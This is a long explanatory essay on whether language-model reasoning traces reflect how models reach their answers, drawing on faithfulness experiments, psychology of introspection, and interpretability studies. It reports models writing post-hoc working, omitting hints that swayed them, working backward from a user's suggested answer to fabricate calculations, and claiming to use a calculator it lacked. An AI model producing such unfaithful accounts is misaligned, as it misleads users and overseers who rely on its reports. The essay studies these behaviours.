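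The network learned to use dots only when its training also included worked solutions that split the problem into independent parts. Solutions in which later steps built on earlier ones, as in most human working, didn't teach it to use them. Dots also can't help with a long series of cup swaps, because they allow more computation in parallel but not more steps in sequence. A dot is the same token whatever the network has just computed, so it carries no result from the last layer back to the first.

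### Cutting traces short and adding mistakes

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic ran the first broad set of interventions on ordinary traces. They mostly used a 175-billion-parameter model, which wrote about four sentences of reasoning for each multiple-choice question. In one test, they cut each trace off after each sentence in turn and made the model answer from what was left. In another, they had a language model insert a mistake into one sentence and let the original model continue from there.

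The table gives results for five of their eight sets of questions. The last two columns show roughly how often the answer changed, averaged over all the places where the researchers cut or altered the trace.

| Questions | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace | Answer differed after a cut | Answer differed after a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
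| Logic from a civil service exam | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| Exams in 57 subjects | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
| Choosing how a text continues | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
| Easy school science | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

The model's answers depended heavily on the trace in algebra, but on easy science questions it nearly always gave the same answer however the researchers changed the trace. In one algebra problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20% in the trace, the model used the wrong number in its calculation and got 6%. That wasn't one of the options, and the model chose 4.67%.

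A model can depend on its trace without benefiting much from it. On the logic questions, the trace often changed the answer but improved accuracy by only one point, so it must have made nearly as many answers wrong as it corrected.

Lanham and colleagues also replaced traces with dots, which didn't improve accuracy. Having a model reword the traces barely reduced accuracy, so the original wording is unlikely to have carried hidden useful information. On seven of the eight question sets, writing a trace changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than it changed a 175-billion-parameter model's. The larger model could already answer more of the questions without writing one.

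These models are long out of date, and four sentences are much shorter than the pages a reasoning model writes. But later experiments on reasoning models have found the same dependence on difficulty.

### Traces from the wrong maze

Kambhampati's group changed the traces a model learns from. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues trained small networks from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. A standard search algorithm called A* solved each maze, and its record of every square it considered served as the trace. Because A* follows exact rules, a program could check every step the networks later wrote, which isn't possible for pages of English.

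The researchers then shuffled the traces, so that each maze in the training data came with its own correct path but the search record of some other maze. The networks learned from 500,000 examples, and some went on to reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths:

| Traces in the training data | Correct paths | Correct paths after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | |
| From the same maze | 79.9% | 89.6% |
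| From a different maze | 83.3% | 99.5% |

On a second type of maze, with walls placed at random, irrelevant traces had an even larger advantage over correct ones, with 89.1% accuracy against 56.2% before reinforcement learning. When the researchers mixed correct and shuffled traces, accuracy dipped and then recovered as the shuffled share approached 100%. They suggest that the network's performance depends more on whether the traces follow a consistent pattern than on whether they are meaningful.

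Networks trained on correct traces didn't always reason correctly either. On mazes that needed longer searches than any in training, only about half of the correct paths came after a valid trace. For the random-wall network, reinforcement learning raised the share of paths that were correct from 56% to 89%, but the share of those correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81% to 43%. This is evidence that rewarding right answers doesn't necessarily improve the reasoning written before them.

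The traces were shuffled in the training data, so the result doesn't show that a network trained on correct traces ignores them. Training only on irrelevant traces would teach a network to work directly from the maze. The network still had to write something to do well, since the one without traces found only 10% of the paths. Irrelevant traces may work like dots, by giving the network more tokens in which to compute.

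These networks had about 380 million parameters and were trained only on mazes. However, Valmeekam and colleagues got largely similar results when they gave the same training to Qwen3 8B, an existing language model. Kambhampati and colleagues also report that models from the Llama and Qwen families learned to answer questions at least as well from incorrect traces as from correct ones. So the effect also occurs in existing language models, but in each case the researchers had trained the model on a narrow task with traces they supplied. A reasoning model develops its traces across many kinds of problems and may use them differently.

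### Settling on an answer early

Experiments on finished reasoning models avoid that difficulty. In a 2025 study described by Quanta Magazine, researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, found that 30% to 60% of the steps in leading open models' traces had "minimal causal impact" on the answers to math questions. Removing half the steps hardly reduced accuracy.

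Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, examined when the answer becomes fixed. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on multiple-choice questions and, at each point in a trace, predicted the model's final answer in three ways:

- A probe, which is a small program trained to recognise patterns in a network's internal activity, predicted the answer from that activity.
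- The researchers cut the trace off and made the model choose an option.
- Another language model read the trace up to that point and judged which answer, if any, it had settled on.

On a broad exam that mostly tests recall, the first two methods could often predict the answer from the start, long before the reader could. On graduate-level science questions, R1's answer emerged gradually, and all three methods improved at about the same rate. The researchers measured the mismatch between the probe and the reader by how differently their accuracy rose over the trace. R1's mismatch was 0.417 on the recall exam and 0.012 on the science questions. For gpt-oss-120b, the mismatch was 0.435 and 0.227, so its traces lagged behind its internal state even on hard questions.

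On one recall question, about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe predicted R1's answer with more than 90% confidence as soon as the question ended. R1 still wrote that it needed to "recall" the term and went through all four options three times. On a question about Python 3, by contrast, R1 at first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2. It then wrote that the two versions differ, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time.

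Second thoughts in the written reasoning were at least partly genuine. On the recall exam, the probe was at least 90% confident throughout 215 of 522 traces. Reconsiderations, realisations and reversals together appeared 0.020 times per step in those traces, compared with 0.045 in the others. This counts against Kambhampati and colleagues' claim that an "aha" can't mark a sudden internal change because a model has no such internal state. But the evidence is weak, because Boppana and colleagues couldn't find a consistent order in which the words and the internal shifts occurred.

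In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked only at traces that had clearly helped, leaving out questions the model could answer correctly without one. Even in these traces, the models usually reached their final answer abruptly, often within a single sentence, and then kept writing. Google's Gemma 4 26B reached it after 13% to 23% of the trace, depending on the set of questions, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Much of the remaining text was hedging and rechecking.

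To test whether the two parts of the trace differ, the researchers altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's work on hard competition problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the turning point, the answer stayed intact in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed 20% of those after it. When they changed half the numbers, the figures were 27% and 72%. The comparison somewhat favours the later part, because the model could still read the undamaged earlier part when the later numbers were changed, but had only the damaged part when the earlier numbers were changed.

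Scalena and colleagues conclude that the later reasoning steps have little or no influence on the answer. That is true of the traces they measured, but it doesn't show that checking is useless. When a person checks a correct sum, the answer stays the same, but the check could have changed it if the sum had been wrong. To find out whether a model's checks work, researchers would have to plant an error before the check and see whether the model catches it.

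### Which steps matter?

Some steps do change the outcome a great deal, and it would be useful to recognise them by reading. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of each step by making a model continue its trace 50 times from just before the step and 50 times from just after it:

importance = chance of reaching the original answer from after the step − chance from before it

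In one geometry problem, the model wrote two very similar sentences. In the first, it suggested that it might have made an error in the setup, and this had no effect on its chance of reaching the final answer. In the second, it suggested an error in the coordinates of point A. This led it to find a wrong sign and raised the chance from about 52% to 94%.

Such steps were rare. Du and colleagues tested small Qwen3 models on mathematics problems, and only 1.8% of steps in the main test set changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. Other language models were poor at finding these steps from the text. Training them to do so helped, but mainly with traces that ended in a wrong answer. Among the 0.5% of steps that the trained models rated most important, 55% to 60% really were important when the answer was wrong, but only 8% to 16% were when it was right. Noisy measurements made perfect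 scores impossible, but scores above 60% were still possible in both cases. Someone skimming a successful trace for an "aha" probably can't pick out the decisive steps if models trained to find them can't.

The other 98% of steps may still contribute to the answer. A model that tracked the cups flawlessly would find the ball wherever the researchers restarted it, so every step would have an importance of zero. Yet it might fail if they erased the positions it had written and made it answer at once. Du and colleagues' measure picks out moments when the outcome was in doubt, and they acknowledge that a logically necessary step can score zero.

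The same point affects another of their findings. When they switched on the smallest model's reasoning mode, the share of attempts with a good chance of success at every step rose from 24% to 61%. They take this to mean that the model has effectively solved more of the problems before it starts to write. But each continuation includes the rest of the reasoning, so a high chance at the start may only mean that the model reliably works the problem out as it writes.

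### Computation or cue?

There are two competing explanations of why traces help. One is that a trace carries out computation that the model couldn't fit into a single run, as with the cups. The other, which Kambhampati favours, is that the trace acts as a cue, like mumbling to yourself to jog your memory. He told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", something between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. If so, the words in a trace may help without describing any process that leads to the answer.

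In *Position*, Kambhampati and colleagues put a version of this idea more formally. For a task *T*, they suppose, there is some extra text *A* such that

chance of solving *T* when given *T* + *A* > chance of solving *T* when given *T* alone

Training teaches the model to produce a suitable *A* for each task, but the inequality doesn't require *A* to make sense to a reader. The paper calls this a speculative research direction, and mainly asks researchers to stop treating traces as thoughts until they have evidence. The inequality is also too general to decide between the two explanations, because a correct calculation would satisfy it too.

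The results that favour computation come from problems with many dependent steps. There are ten ways to swap two of five cups, so there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of 20 swaps, far too many for a model to have stored the answers. A model that reliably follows long random sequences must be working them out. The television problem also points to computation, because when the percentage was altered, the model's next result was the one the wrong number implied. So does the damage Scalena and colleagues caused by changing numbers early in a trace, though the changed numbers could also have led to wrong answers by acting as faulty cues.

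The results that favour cues come mostly from recall questions and from training on bad traces. If a model can learn as much from incorrect working as from correct working, it can't be learning the method that the working describes. But the maze networks support retrieval less than they seem to, because they had never read any human reasoning and so their irrelevant traces can't have prompted a memory of it. Extra room for computation explains their success at least as well. Under this third explanation, the networks need the tokens for computation that the words don't reveal.

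Both explanations can also be true of the same trace. A model might retrieve "2 × 3 = 6" from memory, write it down, and use the 6 in the next step. It would then be computing the answer through a series of recalled steps, which is also how most people do long multiplication.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to the leading models. The network in the dots experiment had 34 million parameters, and Du and colleagues' models had at most 8 billion. The researchers who spoke to Quanta Magazine accepted that negative findings about reasoning models, particularly small open ones, may not carry over to the newest products. Boppana and colleagues found that on the recall exam, R1's answer was available earlier than those of smaller models trained on its output, consistent with Lanham and colleagues' earlier finding that larger models relied less on their traces. So on any given question,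 a stronger model's answer is less likely to depend on its trace. But people also give stronger models harder problems, on which the trace is more likely to be necessary.

### Before and after the answer is settled

The experiments most consistently support a distinction between traces that the answer depends on and traces that the model writes after its answer is already settled, which are called post-hoc reasoning. Which kind a trace is depends on both the model and the question, so the same lines of algebra could be necessary for one model and post-hoc for another.

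A reasoning trace is more likely to be informative when the model needs it to reach the answer. If a later step depends on an earlier result, the model usually has to write that result down, where a reader can check it. When the answer is already settled, the model doesn't need the text to reach it, and a reward for correct answers doesn't encourage the model to make the text accurate. This is why, in METR's hint tests, models that had to do a calculation to use a clue almost always wrote out the calculation in the trace.

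A comparison across languages fits this account. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) reports that on knowledge questions, mistakes planted in a trace affected the answer more in languages with less training text. Presumably the model had learned the facts less well in those languages and relied more on what it had written. This trend was mostly weaker or absent on reasoning tasks. A clue in the question can make the answer depend less on the trace. When Du and colleagues asked a small model for moral verdicts on 100 personal stories, 58% of its traces contained at least one step that clearly changed the likely answer. After they added a hint about the verdict, only 15% did.

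A trace that the answer depends on doesn't always reveal the reasoning. The network that solved the codes puzzle needed its dots, but they revealed nothing. An account written after the fact can also be true, since Ben might solve the equation in his head and then write out how he did it. Jia and colleagues separate three properties: whether the trace contains enough to determine the answer, whether it captures everything in the question that influenced the answer, and whether changing it would change the answer. A trace can have the third property without the second, as when METR's models wrote out a calculation but didn't acknowledge the clue behind it.

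A trace that helps a model doesn't necessarily help a reader. Kambhampati and colleagues describe experiments in which R1's long, meandering traces were the most useful for training other models, but people rated them the least interpretable. Models trained on the traces that people found easiest to follow were less accurate.

The bat-and-ball puzzle at its usual prices is so widely known that a model can probably answer "five cents" at once, and any algebra it writes first likely justifies an answer it already has. With prices of $7.43 and $2.19, a weaker model may need the same algebra to get the answer.

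## Do people know how they reason?

When a model already has "five cents" and writes algebra to justify it, it does what Ada did with her homework. Critics often cite such traces as evidence that models don't reason like people. This argument works only if people usually describe their own reasoning faithfully, and psychologists have long doubted that they do.

### Stockings, detergent and two cords

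The best-known attack on people's self-knowledge is Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked about it.

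In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Eight cues of this kind doubled the average share of students who gave the related word (here, "Tide") from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered the pairs, but they hardly ever gave them as a reason. They explained that Tide is the best-known detergent, or that their mother uses it. About a third did accept that the pairs had probably affected them when the researchers suggested it. To see whether this was real awareness, Nisbett and Wilson calculated a ratio for each word:

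awareness ratio = students who reported an influence ÷ estimated number of students influenced

The ratios ranged from 0 to 244%. At the highest ratio, about 24 students reported an influence for every 10 who had been influenced.

Both experiments work much like a hint test, and so does an older one that Nisbett and Wilson describe. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving as he walked around the room, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even under persistent questioning. Some had also seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which didn't help anyone solve the problem. All of them said the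 twirling had helped and denied that the moving cord had played any part.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain themselves by judging what would plausibly cause such behaviour. If so, an outsider should give much the same explanation. Nisbett and a colleague, Nancy Bellows, tested this with a job applicant's file in which they varied five details, such as whether she was attractive or had spilled coffee at her interview. Participants rated the applicant and estimated how each detail had affected their ratings. Outsiders who had never seen the file made the same estimates:

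| Rating | Correlation of participants' estimates with real effects | Correlation of participants' estimates with outsiders' |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Likability | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Participants were right about intelligence, but outsiders were just as accurate (0.98). Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that an accurate report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's. This test is also useful for AI models.

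The experiments have weaknesses. Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations where they expected people to be wrong, and they acknowledge that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. A later reanalysis of the job-applicant study concluded that its statistical tests were inappropriate and that participants did have some access to their own thinking. The stockings experiment also doesn't show which shoppers were mistaken, since anyone who took the rightmost pair might have chosen the same pair in another position.

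### Reasons for a choice nobody made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to test whether individual people would give reasons for a choice they hadn't made. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. In 3 of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

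In 13% of 354 trials, people noticed at once that the face they had chosen had been swapped for one they had turned down. They noticed at most 26% of the swaps, including those they reported only later. In the other trials, people explained why they had preferred the face they had turned down, and raters found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices. Some people mentioned features that only the wrong face had, which can't have influenced their choice. A few described the face they had originally picked, so the real reasons were not always lost.

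Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards ruled out the possibility that people had noticed but were afraid to say so. The researchers call the effect choice blindness, and it isn't limited to faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) secretly swapped jams and teas that people had just chosen, and people detected no more than a third of the swaps. Even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they detected no more than half.

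Choice blindness shows that people can sincerely give reasons that had nothing to do with their choice, but not that they invent their reasons when nobody has swapped anything. A quick preference between two strangers' faces may also involve few reasons that anyone could report.

The most extreme cases come from patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. In most of these patients, only the left half can speak. In Scientific American's *The Split Brain Revisited* (1998), the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga describes showing a chicken's foot to a patient's left hemisphere and a snow scene to the right. The patient pointed to matching pictures, a chicken with the right hand and a shovel with the left. The speaking hemisphere had no information about the snow, but when Gazzaniga asked about the shovel, the patient said it was for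 cleaning out the chicken shed. *A little history goes a long way* (LeDoux, Michel and Lau, 2020) recounts a similar case in which the right hemisphere received an instruction to stand. The patient stood and explained that he needed to stretch.

Gazzaniga attributes such stories to an "interpreter" in the left hemisphere that constantly looks for explanations. These patients could not have known the true cause, which makes the evidence especially clear. But they were few and their brains were unusual, so extending the point to everyone else requires the experiments with stockings and faces.

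### Why give reasons at all?

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber have tried to explain why people give reasons so easily even if they often don't know their real ones. In a 2011 paper and their book *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), they argue that people reach most conclusions by intuition, without observing how, and that the ability to give reasons evolved mainly to help people justify their actions to others, persuade them, and judge their arguments.

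Some of the evidence comes from Wason's card task. When the rule is that a card with a vowel has an even number on the back, many people wrongly turn over the E and the 4. Those are the right cards if the rule is that a card with a vowel does *not* have an even number on the back. In 1975 Wason and Jonathan Evans found that people mostly chose the cards the rule mentioned in both versions, but explained their choices differently. They wrote that they were trying to prove the rule false when their choice was right, which is the correct logic, but the same people wrote that they were trying to prove it true when their choice was wrong. Their explanations fitted their choices and probably came after them.

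Mercier and Sperber's theory also predicts that people will be lenient with their own arguments and strict with those of others. Mercier and several colleagues, including Johansson and Hall, tested this in 2016 by showing people an argument they had written themselves as if someone else had written it. Of those who didn't notice the trick, more than half rejected their own argument, and they were more likely to do so when it was invalid. Discussion helps because people judge each other's arguments more strictly than their own. In a 1998 study of Wason's task, about 9% of people working alone got the right answer, compared with 75% of groups.

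A claim about why an ability evolved is hard to test, and people also reason in private, for instance to plan a journey. A reason meant to persuade can still be true. Ben's equation would convince his teacher, and he also used it to get the answer.

### Thinking aloud

Nisbett and Wilson's participants had to explain themselves afterwards. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that people give much better reports if they say what is on their mind while they work. According to their model, people can report whatever they are currently attending to, because it is in short-term memory. Saying it aloud may slow them down but doesn't otherwise change their thinking. Asking them to give reasons or to describe things they wouldn't normally notice does change it, because they then have to work out an answer.

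Reports of this kind agree closely with behaviour. In one series of experiments that Ericsson and Simon cite, people stated a rule before they sorted each card. They broke the rule they had stated in only 11 of 34,408 trials. Even sudden insights looked gradual in recordings of people thinking aloud, because the recordings included the steps leading up to them.

Ericsson and Simon accepted most of Nisbett and Wilson's findings but argued that the questions asked for information participants didn't have. A shopper has no memory of how other shoppers reacted to stockings in a different order, and someone asked why they tolerated more electric shock than average can only speculate. Ericsson and Simon also pointed out that, in Maier's experiment, everyone who failed to mention the hint described the solution as arriving in a single step.

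Thinking aloud still leaves a lot out. People don't report steps that practice has made automatic, and they tend to fall silent when a problem gets hard. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's warning that a record of someone thinking aloud is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains".

### Reporting what mattered

Later research also suggests that people know more about their decisions than Nisbett and Wilson thought. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that differed in nine ways, such as a home's size or kitchen quality. They estimated from the choices how much weight each person gave each feature, and compared these estimates with the weights the person reported. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies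 of homes, and 0.57 for films. Earlier studies typically found 0.40 to 0.70, according to *Parental rights or parental wrongs* (2024).

About half the people choosing homes relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but the correlations stayed high (0.75 and 0.82) when those people were excluded. People were also clearly better at naming the weights they gave each feature than observers who saw all their choices and earned money for accuracy. However, the researchers had told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose, which shoppers don't usually do. People were worse at describing how they combined the features. Only 35% to 47% described this entirely correctly, compared with 17% expected from guessing.

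Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, ran a similar test on two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They trained the models on 5,000 choices by 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat. Each character had five random weights, which never appeared in the training text, so common sense couldn't reveal whether this Macbeth liked high ceilings. The table gives the correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights their choices implied:

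| Model | Before learning the preferences | After learning them | After practice at accurate reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Practice also made the models better at reporting preferences that the researchers had not trained into them. The final figures look close to the human ones, but Morris and colleagues averaged a separate correlation for each person, while Plunkett and colleagues pooled features from many kinds of choice. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the models may not have examined anything internal. Training a model to choose low ceilings may simply have taught it to say that it prefers them.

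### Can models detect their own internal states?

Other experiments test more directly whether a model has access to its own workings. In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues found that trained models could predict their own behaviour better than another model with the same information, so they passed the outsider test. But a model could do this by working out its answer and then describing that answer, without knowing how it got there.

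In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined two further lines of evidence. In one, models had learned to predict labels that researchers derived from the models' internal activity. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers given only the input text did at least as well, so this result fails the outsider test.

The other came from Jack Lindsey at Anthropic, who added a pattern representing a concept to the internal activity of Claude models. The models sometimes detected this. Singh and colleagues suspected that the models were detecting only that something was unusual, so they added trials in which the prompt pushed a model towards a concept without anyone tampering with its internal activity. Four open models often mistook these trials for real tampering, even when told to distinguish the two. Outsiders did not have access to the Claude model that Lindsey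 used, and it might have done better.

Results on open models vary a great deal with the task. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, asked eight of them whether someone had altered their computation, and none beat chance, although the information needed to answer was present inside them. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, showed a model nine sentences, disturbed its internal activity during one, and asked which it was. At the best setting, the model was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. When they disturbed the activity a few layers later, its accuracy was only 37.7%.

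Even the high score may not mean much. A simple probe located the disturbance 98.3% of the time early in the model's training, when the model's own answers were still guesses, and 37.2% of the time before any training. A strong disturbance is evidently easy to detect, so a model that can report one may still be unable to report how it solved a sum.

### Do people think in words?

A spoken or written account could also mislead because the thinking wasn't in words. Evelina Fedorenko, whose group compared people's response times with the length of R1's traces, has long studied how language and thought are related in the brain. Her group finds each person's language network by comparing brain activity while they read sentences with activity while they read strings of made-up words. The same people then do other tasks in the scanner. The language network responds strongly to speech and text, but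 hardly at all to arithmetic or logic problems, which mainly activate other areas.

A scan can't show that those other areas could work alone. People who have lost most of their language after a stroke provide better evidence. Some can no longer produce or understand sentences but can still do arithmetic, solve logic problems or play chess. In a 2024 article in *Nature*, Fedorenko and two colleagues concluded that language is mainly a tool for communication and that people don't need it for thought.

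The patients had learned arithmetic and chess before their strokes, presumably with a lot of help from language, so the evidence is more about using these skills than learning them. It also doesn't rule out that talking to yourself helps, especially with a long problem where you might lose your place. But if Fedorenko is right, a person who thinks aloud is often translating thoughts into words. Ericsson and Simon allowed for this, and expected the translation to take extra time without changing the course of the thought.

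### Which human account is most like a trace?

A model writes its trace while working on a problem, so the trace is more like thinking aloud than like the explanations Nisbett and Wilson collected. Those explanations are closer to what a model writes when a user asks afterward how it reached its answer.

| Account | When it appears | Does the answer depend on it? |
|---|---|---|
| A person thinking aloud | During the task | Usually not, according to Ericsson and Simon |
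| A person's working on paper | During the task | Often |
| A person's later explanation | After the answer | No |
| A model's trace | Before the final answer | Sometimes, especially on hard problems |
| A model's later explanation | After the answer | No |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned using a clue in a quarter of traces, and a third or fewer of Maier's participants mentioned his hint. These figures aren't directly comparable, because Maier's participants gave their accounts afterwards and a moving cord is easier to overlook than a sentence in the question. A fair comparison would require giving the same written clues to people who are thinking aloud.

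Until someone does that, a model's false explanation after the fact is weak evidence that it differs from people, who give such explanations too. An omission from a trace isn't much stronger evidence, since people thinking aloud also leave things out. The steps that a trace does include are stronger evidence of a difference. According to Ericsson and Simon, the steps that people report as they work are mostly real. R1 sometimes went through every option on a recall question even though a probe could already read its final answer from its internal activity. A person who knew the answer would normally just give it, unless asked to show their working.

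The incentives differ as well. People thinking aloud in an experiment gain nothing by sounding convincing. Developers reward models for right answers, and some have also rewarded them for traces that users find pleasant to read. Mercier and Sperber would say that people face similar pressure to please an audience when they explain themselves in everyday life, which is another way a trace can resemble the less reliable kind of human account.

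A model may need its trace to solve a hard problem, which makes the trace different from speech. If Ben is solving the bat-and-ball problem aloud and the teacher asks him to be quiet, he will probably still get five cents. The trace is more like the equation Ben writes down than like anything he says about it.

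## What happens inside a model while it reasons?

The teacher has to infer how Ben solved his equation from his answers, his mistakes and his scratch paper. By contrast, researchers who have a language model's parameters can record every number the model computes on the way to an answer, change some of them, and run the model again. But there are billions of these numbers, and none of them has a label.

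### Reading and altering internal activity

For each token, each layer of a network produces a list of a few thousand numbers. A concept such as "Texas" usually corresponds to a pattern across the list, not to any single number, so researchers first have to find the pattern.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) searched for such patterns in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a substitute for part of the network. The substitute is built from 30 million components called features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers could often infer what a feature stands for, such as Texas or numbers ending in 6, from the texts that activate it. For a given prompt, they could then diagram which features strengthened or weakened which others, up to the model's prediction of the next word.

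The substitute copies the real model imperfectly, so the diagram is only a hypothesis about the model. Even a pattern that is present in the real model might not affect the answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares such a pattern to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. Correlation alone can't show whether a pattern affects the answer, so researchers change the pattern and see whether the answer changes, as Studdiford and Lupyan did with attention heads.

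In one test, Anthropic's researchers asked Claude to choose a sport silently and then name it. Just before Claude answered, the pattern for "soccer" was active. When the researchers replaced it with an equally strong pattern for "rugby", Claude answered "rugby".

A swap like this is better evidence than switching something off, because damage alone would rarely produce the specific answer that matches the new pattern.

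Lindsey and colleagues reached a satisfying understanding of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and published the cases that worked. Their examples show that a mechanism exists in this model, but not how common it is.

### Adding 36 and 59

At school, people learn to add numbers like 36 and 59 from right to left. They work out 6 + 9 = 15, write the 5, carry the 1, and then add 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. They can't finish the tens until they have the carry.

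Claude 3.5 Haiku also answers 95, but Lindsey and colleagues found two pathways that work side by side:

| Pathway | What it starts from | What it arrives at |
|---|---|---|
| Size | One number is near 36 and the other near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | One number ends in 6 and the other in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |

The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the estimate can be off by almost 5 in either direction and still lead to the right one. This method needs no carrying, and the two pathways can run at the same time. That suits a network that can do many computations in parallel but only a limited number of steps in a row.

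When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They also traced the answer in this longer conversation and found that the model had used the same features as before, so the explanation was false. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text but learned to add in a different way, and nothing in its training forced its explanations to match its method.

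The model gave an answer and an explanation that a person might give, but it reached the answer differently. It wrote the explanation after the answer, though, and people's explanations after the fact are often wrong too. The experiment didn't test what happens when the model writes out the carrying first, which would make those digits part of the computation. The model's method also partly resembles a person's, since it has memorised the sums of single digits, as people do.

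The model also uses those memorised sums in places that don't look like arithmetic. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When the model predicted the year in a reference to that volume, the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was active. The researchers replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers that end in 9, and the prediction changed to 1998.

### From Dallas to Austin

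Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Getting the right answer, Austin, seems to take two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. But the model might have memorised a similar sentence, as Ada memorised "five cents".

The diagram contained both steps. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, and these combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". The researchers then altered the real model:

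| Change inside the model | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Suppressed "Dallas" | Named other state capitals |
| Suppressed "say a capital" | Gave an answer that wasn't a capital |
| Replaced "Texas" with "California" | Answered "Sacramento" |

The last result is the most persuasive because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain it, since the prompt still mentioned Dallas. The model must have been looking up the capital of whichever state it was representing at that point.

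The diagram also contained a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin". The model therefore appears to have reasoned and remembered at the same time, with both contributing to the answer. Lindsey and colleagues found several pathways working in parallel on almost every prompt they studied.

The word "Texas" appears in neither the question nor the answer, and a model can leave other reasoning steps unwritten too. In a medical example, a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant had high blood pressure and pain in the upper right of her abdomen. The model had to choose one more symptom to check for, and it chose disturbed vision. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, were active inside the model, though nobody had mentioned the condition. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model chose loss of appetite instead, which would fit a bile duct disorder, the other diagnosis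 it had represented.

A doctor might reason in a similar way. But this was a textbook case, and on similar prompts the model applied many rules of thumb in parallel, some less medically sound than others.

The model can also plan words before it writes them. After the first line of a rhyming couplet ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the second line began, and suppressing them changed how that line ended. So writing one token at a time doesn't prevent a model from planning. However, the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

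### Working backwards from a suggested answer

In hint tests, researchers add a clue and infer that it influenced the model if the answer changes. Lindsey and colleagues followed a clue through a model's internal computation.

The researchers asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. The model can't compute this cosine directly. The user claimed to have worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model then wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to get 4. (In radians, the cosine is about 0.76.) But the diagram showed that the model had worked backward from the user's answer. It took the 4 from the user's suggestion and the 5 from the coming multiplication, then divided 4 by 5 to get 0.8. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model produced working that led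 to the new one.

When the user made no suggestion, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation in the diagram, though their method may have missed one. When the problem required the square root of 0.64 instead, the model did compute the square root of 64, and it reached the right answer whatever the user suggested.

The two pieces of working would look equally tidy to a reader, but the model could do only one of the calculations. The diagram doesn't show why the model used the suggestion at all, because the method takes as given which earlier tokens the model attends to.

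### The same tests on newer models

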